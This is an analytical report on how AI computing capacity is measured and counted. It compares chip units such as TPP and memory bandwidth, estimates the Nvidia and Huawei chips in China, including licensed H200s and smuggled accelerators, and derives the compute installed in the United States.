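A chip's arithmetic circuits need numbers to work on, which come from the chip's memory. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which those numbers arrive.

| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 296 trillion | 1,979 trillion | 1,979 trillion |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 15,832 |
| Memory capacity | 96 GB | 80 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per second | 4.0 TB | 3.4 TB | 4.8 TB |

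The H20's memory figures are the widely quoted specifications of its original version. The H100's bandwidth follows from IFP's statement that the H200 has 40 percent more. The H20 is by far the slowest of the three at arithmetic, but its memory is larger and faster than the H100's.

This matters most for inference, which means running a trained model. The model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. For every new token, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes and do roughly 140 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter.

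The H20 can read the model from memory 57 times a second, and the H100 can read it 49 times. The H20's arithmetic circuits could handle about 2,100 tokens a second, and the H100's about 14,100. With a single user, memory bandwidth limits both chips, so the H20 is slightly faster.

Companies normally serve many users at once, so reading the model from memory once produces a token for each user. In this simplified calculation, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users, while the H100's total output keeps rising until about 290. At that point, the H100 produces tokens almost seven times as fast as the H20, which is the ratio the TPP figures would suggest.

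Memory capacity can prevent a chip from reaching that point, because each user's conversation also takes up memory. The example model leaves 10 gigabytes free on an H100, 26 on an H20 and 71 on an H200. IFP cites Meta's Llama 2 70B, a real model of this size, as a case where the H200's extra memory gives it twice the output of the H100, even though the two chips have the same TPP.

For inference, an H20 may be worth from 0.15 to about 1.2 H100s. The lower figure is a better guide for training, which needs a lot of arithmetic as well as fast memory. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, McGuire draws the same distinction and says memory bandwidth often matters more than TPP for inference.

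Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit arithmetic rate of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth took more than three years to double. The gap between the two measures is therefore growing, and an older chip falls behind newer ones faster in H100-equivalents than in memory bandwidth.

The peak rate also doesn't account for the speed of the links between chips, so the H800 counts as a full H100 despite its slower links. A large model needs many chips that constantly exchange data, and slow links leave some of the chips' circuits idle.

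Fast links between chips can greatly increase performance. Nvidia claims that a GB200 system runs models 30 times as fast per chip as H200s. IFP attributes a factor of 3.5 to links, since the GB200 system connects 72 chips at high speed and an H200 server connects only eight, and a factor of 2 to 4-bit arithmetic. The remaining factor of 4.3 matches what Nvidia measured for a B200 against an H200 at 8 bits without the larger network, and is well above the 2.3 that peak rates suggest. But Nvidia chose a large model and very fast responses, which favour the new system. The system's advantage fell to 5 times when users accepted slower responses.

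No chip runs at its peak rate all the time, but this affects the share only if exported chips reach a different fraction of their peak than chips in the United States do. If both reach 40 percent, the fraction cancels out. If weak software or slow links between chips lowered the fraction in China, a share based on peak rates would be too high as a measure of useful work.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already collects some of the data that a better conversion would need. Since January 2026, companies seeking case-by-case review have had to report a chip's memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed along with its total processing performance (TPP). BIS also caps both memory bandwidth and TPP. These measures still don't yield a single number, because the right balance between memory and arithmetic depends on the workload.

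### Chinese-made chips

Chips from Huawei and Cambricon do not enter the share of domestic compute, but they do affect the ratio of exports to China's stock and comparisons such as IFP's. Their specifications are uncertain, and Epoch AI uses these values:

| Chip | Peak 8-bit operations per second | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 560–800 trillion | 0.28–0.40 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,500–1,600 trillion | 0.76–0.81 |
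| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 512 trillion | 0.26 |

With these values, Epoch AI converts its estimate of 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 into about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 450,000 to 620,000. Most of the total comes from the 910C, for which Huawei has published no 8-bit rate. Epoch AI assumes this rate is twice the chip's 16-bit rate of 780 to 800 trillion operations per second.

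That assumption favors Huawei in one respect. The 8-bit rates are for whole numbers, but AI developers often prefer floating-point formats, which can represent both very large and very small values. McGuire notes that Hopper chips can calculate directly with 8-bit floating-point numbers, while Huawei's best chips cannot. For work that needs floating point, a 910C would have to use 16 bits, at which it performs 800 trillion operations per second, or 0.4 times the rate of an H100 running at 8 bits.

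Performance in use suggests a value between the two. According to McGuire, researchers at DeepSeek found that the 910C performed 60 percent as well as an H100, although it has about 80 percent of the TPP. If this held for all 910Cs, Huawei's 2025 total would fall from 530,000 H100-equivalents to about 415,000. This result comes from one company and may not apply to other models or to later versions of Huawei's software, which IFP describes as prone to malfunction.

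Sources also disagree about the TPP of the Siyuan 590. The 8-bit rate that Epoch AI uses implies 4,096. Epoch AI also cites a report by the research firm Bernstein that put it at 4,493, and a slide, apparently from a talk by Cambricon's co-founder, with a 16-bit rate that implies 5,520. The chip could therefore count as 0.26, 0.28 or 0.35 of an H100. Only about 110,000 were sold in 2025, so the lowest and highest values change the total by about 10,000 H100-equivalents, much less than the uncertainty about Huawei.

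### The effect on the share

The choice of unit alone can change the share, as this example shows. Suppose Blackwell chips provide half of US compute, measured at 8 bits, and Hopper chips provide the rest. Half is about Blackwell's share of the world total in mid-2026. Suppose also that exports to China equal 4 percent of US compute at 8-bit rates. The ranges for TPP and for the fastest format depend on whether the Blackwell chips are B200s or B300s. The range for memory bandwidth depends on whether the American Hopper chips are H100s or H200s.

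| Unit | If the exports are H200s | If the exports are H20s |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit rate (H100-equivalents) | 4% | 4% |
| TPP | 3.2–4% | 3.2–4% |
| Fastest format on each chip | 2–2.7% | 2–2.7% |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.6–5.5% | 26–31% |

Using TPP instead of H100-equivalents lowers the share by at most a fifth in this example. Giving full credit for 4-bit arithmetic lowers it by a third to a half, and the effect will grow as Blackwell chips replace older ones in the United States. Using memory bandwidth raises the share by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 for H200s and 6 to 8 for H20s. A share that includes many H20s is therefore a poor measure of China's capacity to run models unless it is reported alongside a measure of memory.

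The share of same-model purchases does not depend on the unit at all, because every chip in the calculation has the same specifications.

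## Counting the accelerators that reach China

"Exported to China" can describe chips that US officials have approved, that Nvidia has sold, or that run in a Chinese data centre. For the H200 in 2026, counts at these stages range from tens of thousands to almost 900,000. Smugglers have also brought controlled chips into China, and Chinese companies use others in foreign data centres, so any total depends on which of these chips it includes.

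### From licence to data centre

A licensed chip passes through up to six stages:

- Approval: US officials license a number of chips for sale. The seller may never use the whole licence.
- Order: a Chinese company asks for chips, but either government can still stop the deal and the company can still cancel.
- Sale: Nvidia records revenue when it delivers hardware to its direct customer, which is often a server maker.
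- Shipment: the chips leave for mainland China or Hong Kong.
- Admission: Chinese authorities let the chips into the mainland.
- Installation: a data centre connects the chips and switches them on.

Orders can far exceed deliveries. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards by October 2026, with a combined sticker price above $35 billion, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report carried by the Singapore broadcaster CNA. The orders are strong evidence of demand but do not show that any cards arrived.

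The delay before installation is easier to estimate for American companies. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave, a US cloud company, took about three months to deploy new Nvidia chips in early 2025 and about five weeks by the end of that year. There is no similar estimate for China, so most counts cover chips sold rather than chips installed.

### The H20 in 2024 and 2025

Sales are easiest to count for the H20, because Nvidia designed the chip for China and disclosed some of its revenue. In the quarter that ended in April 2025, Nvidia recorded $4.6 billion of H20 sales, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's Hopper GPUs are now dead to the Chinese market*. A price of about $11,400 is near the middle of the range that Epoch AI assumes for that year, and it gives:

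$4.6 billion ÷ $11,400 ≈ 400,000 chips

400,000 × 0.15 ≈ 60,000 H100e

Epoch AI's full price range of $10,000 to $13,000 per chip gives 354,000 to 460,000 chips, or 53,000 to 69,000 H100e. This assumes that every H20 went to China. Epoch AI knows of one exception, a sale of about $500 million to a customer elsewhere, and considers its effect on the overall estimates negligible.

The new licence requirement stopped Nvidia from shipping another $2.5 billion of H20s in the same quarter, about 220,000 chips at the same price. Counting orders instead of sales would have overstated that quarter's exports by more than half.

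Forecasts were even less reliable. In August 2025 the US government had agreed to let H20 sales resume in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, expected $2 billion to $5 billion of sales that quarter if restrictions eased, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025). That would have been 175,000 to 440,000 chips. But the Chinese government had turned against the H20, citing security risks, and large orders never came. Actual sales were about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of the results. That is some 4,400 chips, so the forecast was 40 to 100 times too high.

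According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the US restriction in April 2025. The paper converts these to about 220,000 H100e. This implies 1.47 million chips at an average of about $12,200 each. IFP's figure of 1.46 million is almost the same. More than 25% of these chips came from the quarter that ended in April 2025.

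Epoch AI's median estimate of Nvidia's official sales to China from 2022 to the end of 2025 is about 400,000 H100e. Subtracting the H20s leaves about 180,000 H100e for earlier chips, mainly the A100, A800 and H800. The figure for earlier chips is less certain because Nvidia has not published separate revenue for the A800 and H800. Epoch AI infers how many of these were sold from what Chinese customers spent with Nvidia at the time, and assumes Chinese customers bought 10 to 20 percent of all A100s before the 2022 controls.

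AMD adds little to the total. It disclosed $390 million in 2025 sales to China of the MI308X, its China-specific chip. That is about 32,500 chips at Epoch AI's assumed price of $12,000 each.

### IDC's count of Nvidia cards

The market research firm IDC estimates that 2.2 million Nvidia cards went to China in 2025. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figure of 400,000 H100e over four years. The two figures differ in how they account for chip performance, the period they cover, and possibly which products they include.

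Chip strength does not fully explain the gap between the count of 2.2 million cards and Epoch AI's total. If all the cards were H20s, they would provide about 330,000 H100e, which is less than Epoch AI's total. But China has bought only about 1.47 million H20s in total, most of them before 2025.

The conflict is worse because IDC's figure covers one year and Epoch AI's covers four. Epoch AI's total converts to roughly 1.65 to 2 million chips over four years, fewer than IDC counts in one. H20s account for 1.47 million of these. The other 180,000 H100e would be 180,000 chips if they were all H800s, or about 560,000 if they were all A100s and A800s.

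Nvidia's financial year does not match the calendar year, but the difference has little effect on the count. Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2026) covers 27 January 2025 to 25 January 2026, so its first quarter leaves out most of January 2025. H20 sales before that quarter averaged roughly $1 billion a month, so the missing weeks would add fewer than 100,000 chips, bringing official H20 sales for calendar 2025 to about half a million. Server makers may also have delivered some cards in 2025 that Nvidia sold them in late 2024, but these could not account for a gap of about 1.7 million cards, which is more than all the H20s China ever bought.

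Smuggled chips would explain part of the gap if IDC counts them. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips, which would bring the total accounted for to almost 800,000 and leave about 1.4 million cards unexplained.

The two estimates most likely differ because they count different products. Epoch AI's estimate for China leaves out the weaker cards that Nvidia sells for graphics, workstations and smaller AI models. The order for 3 million RTX Pro 5500s shows that Chinese demand for such cards can be very large. Unless one of the estimates is wrong, the missing 1.4 million would have to be mostly cards of this kind.

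These cards may still matter when the share is measured in compute. If each had the arithmetic rate of an H20, 1.4 million of them would provide 210,000 H100e, 50% more than the official total. Most would fall outside a strict definition of an accelerator, even if their owners run AI models on them.

### What customs statistics can add

Customs records could be used to check company accounts, because they count goods crossing a border. Their main weakness is that international customs codes have no separate category for AI accelerators. An H20 may fall under the same code as a cheap processor, and a server full of H20s under the same code as other computers. The value per item can help identify accelerators, since processors worth $11,000 each are unlikely to be for laptops.

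The country recorded in trade statistics can also be misleading. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so an H20 could go to China without entering the United States, in which case US export statistics would not include it. China's import statistics list goods by country of origin, which for such a chip would normally be Taiwan. If a company in a third country builds the chip into a server, the record may instead show a computer from that country.

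Nvidia's revenue figures by region have a similar problem because they are based on where customers have their headquarters. Customers based in Taiwan account for about 20 percent of Nvidia's revenue, and many of them build servers for other companies. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia estimates 76 percent of its data-centre revenue from these customers relates to final buyers in the United States and Europe. If all the Taiwanese revenue came from data-centre products, just under 5 percent of Nvidia's total revenue would have passed through Taiwanese companies to buyers in other regions, but the figures don't show how much of that went to China.

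The H200 should be easier to trace. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* explains that each chip bound for China must first travel from TSMC to the United States, where the government inspects it and collects a 25 percent duty. It should therefore appear in trade data as a US import from Taiwan and then as a re-export. Analysts who use import data to estimate US compute need to subtract these chips.

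The duty is another possible check. If the customs value equalled Nvidia's sale price, $2.4 billion of H200s would produce $600 million in duty. A much larger sum would suggest that more chips had passed through than Nvidia had sold.

Hong Kong also complicates the count because it keeps customs records separately from the mainland. A chip in a Hong Kong warehouse can appear as a US export to Hong Kong without appearing among mainland imports. Comparing the two sets of records could in principle show how many chips are waiting there.

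### The H200 in 2026

Nvidia's first plan for the H200, which it gave Chinese customers in December 2025, was to ship 40,000 to 80,000 of the chips by mid-February, according to Al Bayan's *«إنفيديا» تبدأ شحن رقائق «إتش 200» المتقدمة إلى الصين قبل منتصف فبراير*, an Arabic-language report citing Reuters. China had not yet approved any purchases, and shipments had not begun by the end of Nvidia's financial year on 25 January.

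The Commerce Department had approved around ten Chinese companies as buyers, but Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress on 14 July that the number of H200s and equivalent chips shipped under licence was still "trivial". His statement covered both the mainland and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

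Beijing was then considering limited imports. The technology publication The Information reported in July that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, for training only. Over the following months, several large Chinese internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s, according to one of CNA's sources. If "several" means three to six, that is 30,000 to 60,000 chips. Small quantities also arrived through intermediaries.

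The best figure for sales comes from Nvidia's results for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Kress, by then interim chief executive, said Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. This was about 2.2 percent of Nvidia's reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter.

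Nvidia did not say how many chips this was. At Epoch AI's 2025 price range of $22,000 to $30,000, it would be 80,000 to 109,000 H200s, which is the same number of H100e. If all ten approved companies had received 10,000 each, the total would be 100,000, within this range. Chinese buyers may have paid more than the 2025 price, which would make the number of chips lower.

The mix of products is also uncertain. Financial Express points out that "licensed Hopper" does not mean only the H200. If Nvidia had earned all $2.4 billion from H20s, it would have sold about 210,000 chips with only 31,000 H100e of compute. That is unlikely because Chinese buyers rejected the H20, but even a modest share of H20s would raise the number of chips and lower their total compute.

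#### The chips in Hong Kong

CNA attributes the report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong to two unnamed people. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all of them, each chip would have cost $4,000, less than a fifth of the lowest price Epoch AI assumes. At normal prices, they would have sold for $13 billion to $18 billion.

Nvidia could not have recorded many of these sales earlier, since shipments were still trivial in mid-July. On 17 November Kress said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. The company's outlook for the next quarter assumed no data-centre compute revenue from the country, according to Mathur (2026) in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*.

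If the number is right, most of the chips in Hong Kong are probably unsold stock. Nvidia could have sold at most 109,000 of them, or 18 percent, during the quarter, and the real figure is probably lower because some of the chips sold that quarter had already reached the mainland. Nvidia normally records revenue when it delivers chips to server makers, so they could hold the rest only under terms that delayed the sale in Nvidia's accounts.

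A stockpile of 600,000 H200s is consistent with Nvidia's accounts. Companies normally value inventory at cost, and Nvidia's costs are about a quarter of its prices, so the stockpile would make up roughly $3.3 billion to $4.5 billion of the $21 billion in inventory Nvidia held at the end of 2025. This does not confirm the figure of 600,000, which still rests on two anonymous sources.

Kress gave no reason for the halt. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Those refusals would explain how so many chips ended up in Hong Kong.

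The choice of stage therefore changes the count by more than a factor of ten:

| Stage | Accelerators | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US approval (Nvidia and AMD) | Almost 900,000 | Six months to May 2026 |
| Arrival in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | November 2026 |
| Sale, inferred from revenue | 80,000–109,000 | Quarter to 25 October 2026 |
| Delivery to large companies in the mainland | Perhaps 30,000–60,000 | By November 2026 |

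US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the figure of 600,000 is relevant to compliance. The last row is the better guide to China's usable compute.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips do not appear in export licence records or in revenue reported as Chinese. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is larger than Epoch's estimate of Nvidia's official sales to China since 2022.

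The researchers made two separate estimates. One starts with chips that disappeared from legitimate supply chains, which they call diversion, and the other with the sellers of smuggled chips inside China.

#### Documented cases of diversion

The diversion estimate begins with a list of cases from indictments and news reports. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for almost 90 percent of that compute.

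The larger involves employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. US prosecutors accuse them of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed servers on to China. Epoch AI converts this into about 80,000 chips and assumes that half were B200s and half were Hoppers:

40,000 × 2.53 + 40,000 × 1 ≈ 141,000 H100e

The indictment explicitly claims that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025, but other passages suggest that most of the chips did. Epoch AI therefore uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion.

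The second case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's checks found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 would amount to about 111,000 H100e if four-fifths were B200s. The missing GPUs are not necessarily in China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went there.

#### The allowance for undetected cases

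Epoch AI first reduces the documented total to account for allegations that may be false or overstated. Besides its allowances for individual cases, it assumes that reports are 80 percent accurate overall, with a range of 61 to 94 percent. It then divides the reduced total by the share of smuggling that it thinks journalists and prosecutors have found. Its median estimate of that share is 25 percent, which would make the true amount four times the reduced total.

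The resulting median is 530,000 H100e. Multiplying that by 25 percent gives about 130,000, so less than half of the documented 282,000 appears to remain after the reductions. The rest of the estimate is undocumented smuggling. The same 130,000 would imply a total of about 165,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent, or 1.3 million at 10 percent.

The evidence for 25 percent is thin and comes partly from estimates that authorities detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud. Epoch AI argues that detection should be easier for chips than for some other illegal trades, because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments. It also gives two different figures for the upper end of its range, 80 percent in the main text and 60 percent in a note.

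#### The market inside China

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* found roughly 70 to 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 for that year and a wider one of 20 to 200 for 2025, when there was less reporting. It assumes each seller sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year.

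Because this range is so wide, the geometric mean of its endpoints is a better midpoint than the arithmetic mean. On that basis, a typical year would have about 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in total. A few very large sellers pull the average up. One of them, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips during the three months when the United States blocked the H20. Epoch AI raises its upper limit for that period to allow for sellers of this size.

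Some end users arrange their own smuggling and never deal with these sellers. Epoch AI assumes that 82 percent of smuggled chips go through the market, so it scales the result up to a median of 700,000 H100e.

#### The combined estimate

| Smuggled compute through 2025 | Median (H100e) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
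| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

To combine the estimates, Epoch AI repeatedly draws one value from each and averages them, giving more weight to diversion. The combined median is still closer to the resale figure because both distributions have a long upper tail, so a very high draw from either one raises the average more than a low draw can lower it.

Averaging also narrows the range, because a high draw from one estimate is often averaged with a lower draw from the other. The narrower range is justified only if the two estimates have largely independent errors. However, several cases appear in both estimates, and the chips that reporters saw for sale in 2025 may overlap with those in the Supermicro case, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published range.

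An earlier estimate by Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology, put the cumulative total at 452,000 H100e. Epoch AI's total is 47 percent higher, but its chip count is only 23 percent higher (466,000 against 378,000). The rest of the difference comes from Epoch AI's assumption that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

Because of that mix, the dollar value of smuggled chips is a poor measure of their compute. The *Financial Times* reported more than $1 billion of smuggled chips during the H20 restriction, which Epoch AI converts to 44,000 H100e. The same money spent on H20s would have bought only about 13,000 H100e, even though smuggled chips sell at a markup.

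Smuggled chips are already in the worldwide sales total, because Nvidia sold them before they were smuggled. Adding them to China's total therefore means subtracting them from another country's. Epoch AI assumes that none came from Nvidia's largest American customers and that most passed through server makers or smaller cloud companies in Asia, so the correction should have little effect on the estimate of US compute.

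### Chips that Chinese companies use abroad

A Chinese company can own chips in a foreign data centre or rent them from a cloud provider. Since October 2023, US rules have required a licence to send controlled chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever it wants to install them. Renting was generally legal as of early 2026 if neither the user nor the purpose was prohibited.

The share of domestic compute counts chips by location, so it excludes chips that Chinese companies use in third countries and treats chips they rent in the United States as US compute. Epoch AI instead counts chips by owner and does not try to measure rentals. For example, ByteDance is a customer of the American cloud company Oracle, reportedly through data centres outside China, and Epoch AI assigns those chips to Oracle.

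Rented compute matters more for assessing what Chinese companies can do. IFP estimates that it supplies 24 percent of China's AI compute. If China itself held about 1.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, rented compute would have added about 590,000, more than Nvidia's official sales to China since 2022.

The total could grow quickly. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China* reports that the November 2026 BIS rules on foreign data centres cover shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Chinese companies have used such chips to train AI models. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rules could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA. That amount would buy 0.9 to 1.6 million B300s at Epoch AI's prices for large systems, or 2.3 to 4.1 million H100e.

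This is more than the whole stock in China at the end of 2025, but it is a loose upper estimate of rented compute because the revenue includes networking equipment and the affected data centres may also serve customers from other countries. Kress said the rules would not affect Nvidia's total revenue because other buyers were waiting for the chips.

### China's total stock

No source gives a complete breakdown of the compute inside China, but Epoch AI's figures allow an approximate one. Epoch AI puts the documented smuggling cases at nearly 300,000 H100e, about a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself. The legal and domestic stock is therefore about 1.2 million H100e. Subtracting 400,000 for Nvidia chips leaves about 800,000, mostly Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2025 production accounts for about 530,000 of these.

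| Compute at the end of 2025 | H100e |
|---|---|
| Official Nvidia sales since 2022 | 400,000 |
| Chinese-made chips and other legal imports | About 800,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |
| Total inside China | About 1.9 million (1.5–2.8 million) |

The range for the total reflects only the uncertainty about smuggling. Smuggled chips make up about a third of the stock at the median, a fifth at the low end and more than half at the high end. Including uncertainty about Huawei's production and the performance of its chips would widen the range.

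The Chinese government's total for the end of 2025 is 1.59 million petaflops. An H100 performs about one petaflops of dense 16-bit arithmetic, so the official total equals about 1.6 million H100e if it uses 16-bit rates, but only 0.8 million if it uses 8-bit rates. The 16-bit result is close to Epoch AI's figure, but the agreement is weak evidence because the government may not count smuggled chips and may include chip types that Epoch AI leaves out.

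The 600,000 licensed H200s in Hong Kong would add almost a third to the stock if they entered the mainland. The H200s that Nvidia sold in the quarter to October 2026 would add only about 4 to 6 percent.

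## Estimating the compute installed in the United States

Without an official count, estimates of US compute start from worldwide chip sales. Analysts subtract the chips in China, estimate how much of the rest is in the United States, and allow for chips that are waiting for installation or have gone out of service. For the end of 2025, the earlier estimates of world sales and of China's stock give this result:

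| Step | Million H100e left | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold worldwide since 2022 | 20 | Company accounts |
| Subtract China's stock (1.9 million) | 18.1 | Nvidia's China revenue, estimates of Chinese production and smuggling |
| Keep the part in the United States (86.6%) | 15.7 | A 2025 dataset of large AI clusters |
| Subtract five weeks of sales, for chips not yet running | 14.2 | Disclosures by one cloud company |
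| Subtract chips more than three years old | 13.9 | A rough estimate of chip lifespan |

China's stock includes Chinese-made and smuggled chips because the worldwide total includes both. The uncertainty in China's stock has little effect on the result. Using the low estimate of 1.5 million raises the 15.7 million in the third row to 16.0 million, and using the high estimate of 2.8 million lowers it to 14.9 million. The location step affects the result more and has weaker evidence.

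### Where the owner is based and where the chips run

Domestic compute counts chips by location, so it would exclude 10,000 H100s that Microsoft ran in Ireland, which a count by owner would treat as American. It also excludes the planned Stargate UAE data centre in Abu Dhabi, which Epoch AI lists under the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati company G42 is to build that campus and run it with several American companies. Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, plans a large data centre in New Jersey, and its chips there would count as US compute.

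Ownership is easier to estimate than location. According to Epoch AI, the five largest American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Adding xAI, with about 550,000 H100e, and the cloud company CoreWeave, with about 850,000, brings the American-owned share to about 78 percent.

These figures measure ownership rather than location, although they are close to common estimates of the share located in the United States. If the five hyperscalers kept a fifth of their compute abroad, about 14 percent of the world total, or 2.8 million H100e, would be American-owned but outside the country. The fraction they actually keep abroad is unknown and probably differs between companies. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) finds that Amazon spreads its AI data centres across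 more regions than the other leading firms do.

### What Nvidia's revenue shows

Nvidia's revenue by region also doesn't show where chips are installed, because the company often bills server makers in Taiwan. If one of them sells servers to an American cloud company that installs them in Finland, sorting sales by billing address assigns the chips to Taiwan, while sorting by the final customer's headquarters assigns them to the United States.

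Nvidia tries to identify the final customers from purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data, according to a filing that Epoch AI quotes. But this only replaces the server maker's home country with the final customer's.

Nvidia's sales of "sovereign AI", its term for projects that build up another country's AI capacity, give a better clue. They made up 15 percent of its data-centre revenue in 2025, and Nvidia says the main customers are in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. If all these chips were installed abroad, hardware in the United States could account for at most 85 percent of that year's data-centre revenue, even before subtracting the hyperscalers' foreign sites. That suggests the 86.6 percent in the table is slightly too high for Nvidia's chips. The limit is not strict, because "sovereign AI" has no clear definition and a foreign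 customer may build in the United States, as Nebius plans to do.

### The 74.4 percent figure

The 86.6 percent comes from the most widely used data on where AI compute is. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power in March 2025. CNAS gives the US share more exactly as 74.4 percent, with 11.5 percent for all other countries except China. That leaves 14.1 percent for China. The US share of compute outside China is therefore:

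74.4 ÷ (74.4 + 11.5) = 86.6 percent

CNAS rounds this to about 85 percent in its calculation of how many chips the January 2026 rule would let China buy.

To build the dataset, the researchers ran automated Google searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", covering 12 days at a time from 2019 to early 2025. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to extract names and chip counts from more than 20,000 web pages. This produced about 2,500 possible clusters, which they then checked. They also used company announcements and the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. Two analysts searched in Chinese for systems in mainland China and Hong Kong.

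A cluster qualified if it was on one campus and, when it opened, had at least 1 percent of the computing power of the world's largest AI cluster. By March 2025 the minimum was about 2,000 H100e. The researchers started with 825 entries and removed planned systems, possible duplicates, doubtful cases and clusters that were too small, which left 470. The remaining clusters had about 850,000 H100e in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union.

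The researchers estimate that the dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute. Scaling up the American figure accordingly gives 4.3 to 8.5 million H100e. This is consistent with the sales data, since chip makers had sold less than 10 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2024, and 74.4 percent of that is less than 7.4 million.

With such a small sample, one site can noticeably change the result. Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, had 200,000 chips and more than a fifth of the American compute in the dataset. Without it, the US share would have been about 70 percent instead of 74. China's share reached about 40 percent in early 2022 before falling, and the researchers were unsure whether this peak was real or a result of missing data.

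The shares also compare 16-bit arithmetic rates, whereas Epoch AI's sales totals use 8-bit rates. In H100e, the US share is about 78 percent, assuming other countries' 16-bit figures convert at the same rate as the EU's. The US share outside China hardly changes, at 87 percent, so this difference has little effect on the table of steps.

#### Uneven coverage

The dataset's low coverage could bias the shares because it varies by company. The dataset includes 43 percent of Meta's reported H100s, 5 percent of Google's and none of Apple's. It also includes 3 percent of ByteDance's Hopper chips, none of Tencent's, and less than 4 percent of Google's TPUs.

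Many of the dataset's Chinese entries give a cluster's performance without naming the chip, so these figures may make its coverage of China look worse than it is. Pilz and colleagues therefore compared their total for China with an estimate by IDC and found that they had captured 10 percent of China's 16-bit compute in 2023 and 20 percent in 2024, which is at least as good as their coverage of the world.

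Dividing each region's observed share by its coverage shows how large the bias could be:

| Assumed coverage (US / China / other countries) | US share of world compute | US share outside China |
|---|---|---|
| Equal everywhere | 74% | 87% |
| 10% / 20% / 10% | 80% | 87% |
| 10% / 10% / 20% | 79% | 93% |
| 20% / 20% / 10% | 67% | 76% |
| 20% / 10% / 10% | 59% | 76% |

The IDC comparison makes the last row unlikely, but it covers only China, and the last column depends on other countries. Governments publish more about their clusters than companies do, so the dataset may overcount countries where public supercomputers are a large part of the total. It may also undercount some countries, because the searches could miss clusters announced in languages other than English or Chinese, and the minimum size excludes small sites.

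The dataset may also overstate the US share because of how it handles unknown locations. Epoch AI lists a planned Oracle cluster with no stated site as being in the United States and gives it coordinates in rural Kansas, the same ones it uses for a rumoured Meta campus. Planned clusters did not count towards the 74.4 percent, but if Epoch AI treated operating clusters the same way, some foreign sites of American companies could have counted as American.

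### Newer location data

More than half of the compute sold by the end of 2025 was sold that year, mostly after the dataset's cut-off in March. If only 75 percent of the 2025 sales outside China went to the United States, the US share of compute outside China would have fallen from 87 to about 80 percent by the end of the year. That would reduce the estimate of US compute by more than a million H100e.

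Later versions of the dataset do not resolve this. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues updated it in September 2025 in *GPU Clusters*, but still gave its coverage as of March. Epoch AI warns that country shares may change dramatically as the world's compute grows. It also rounds the specifications of Chinese systems and hides their names.

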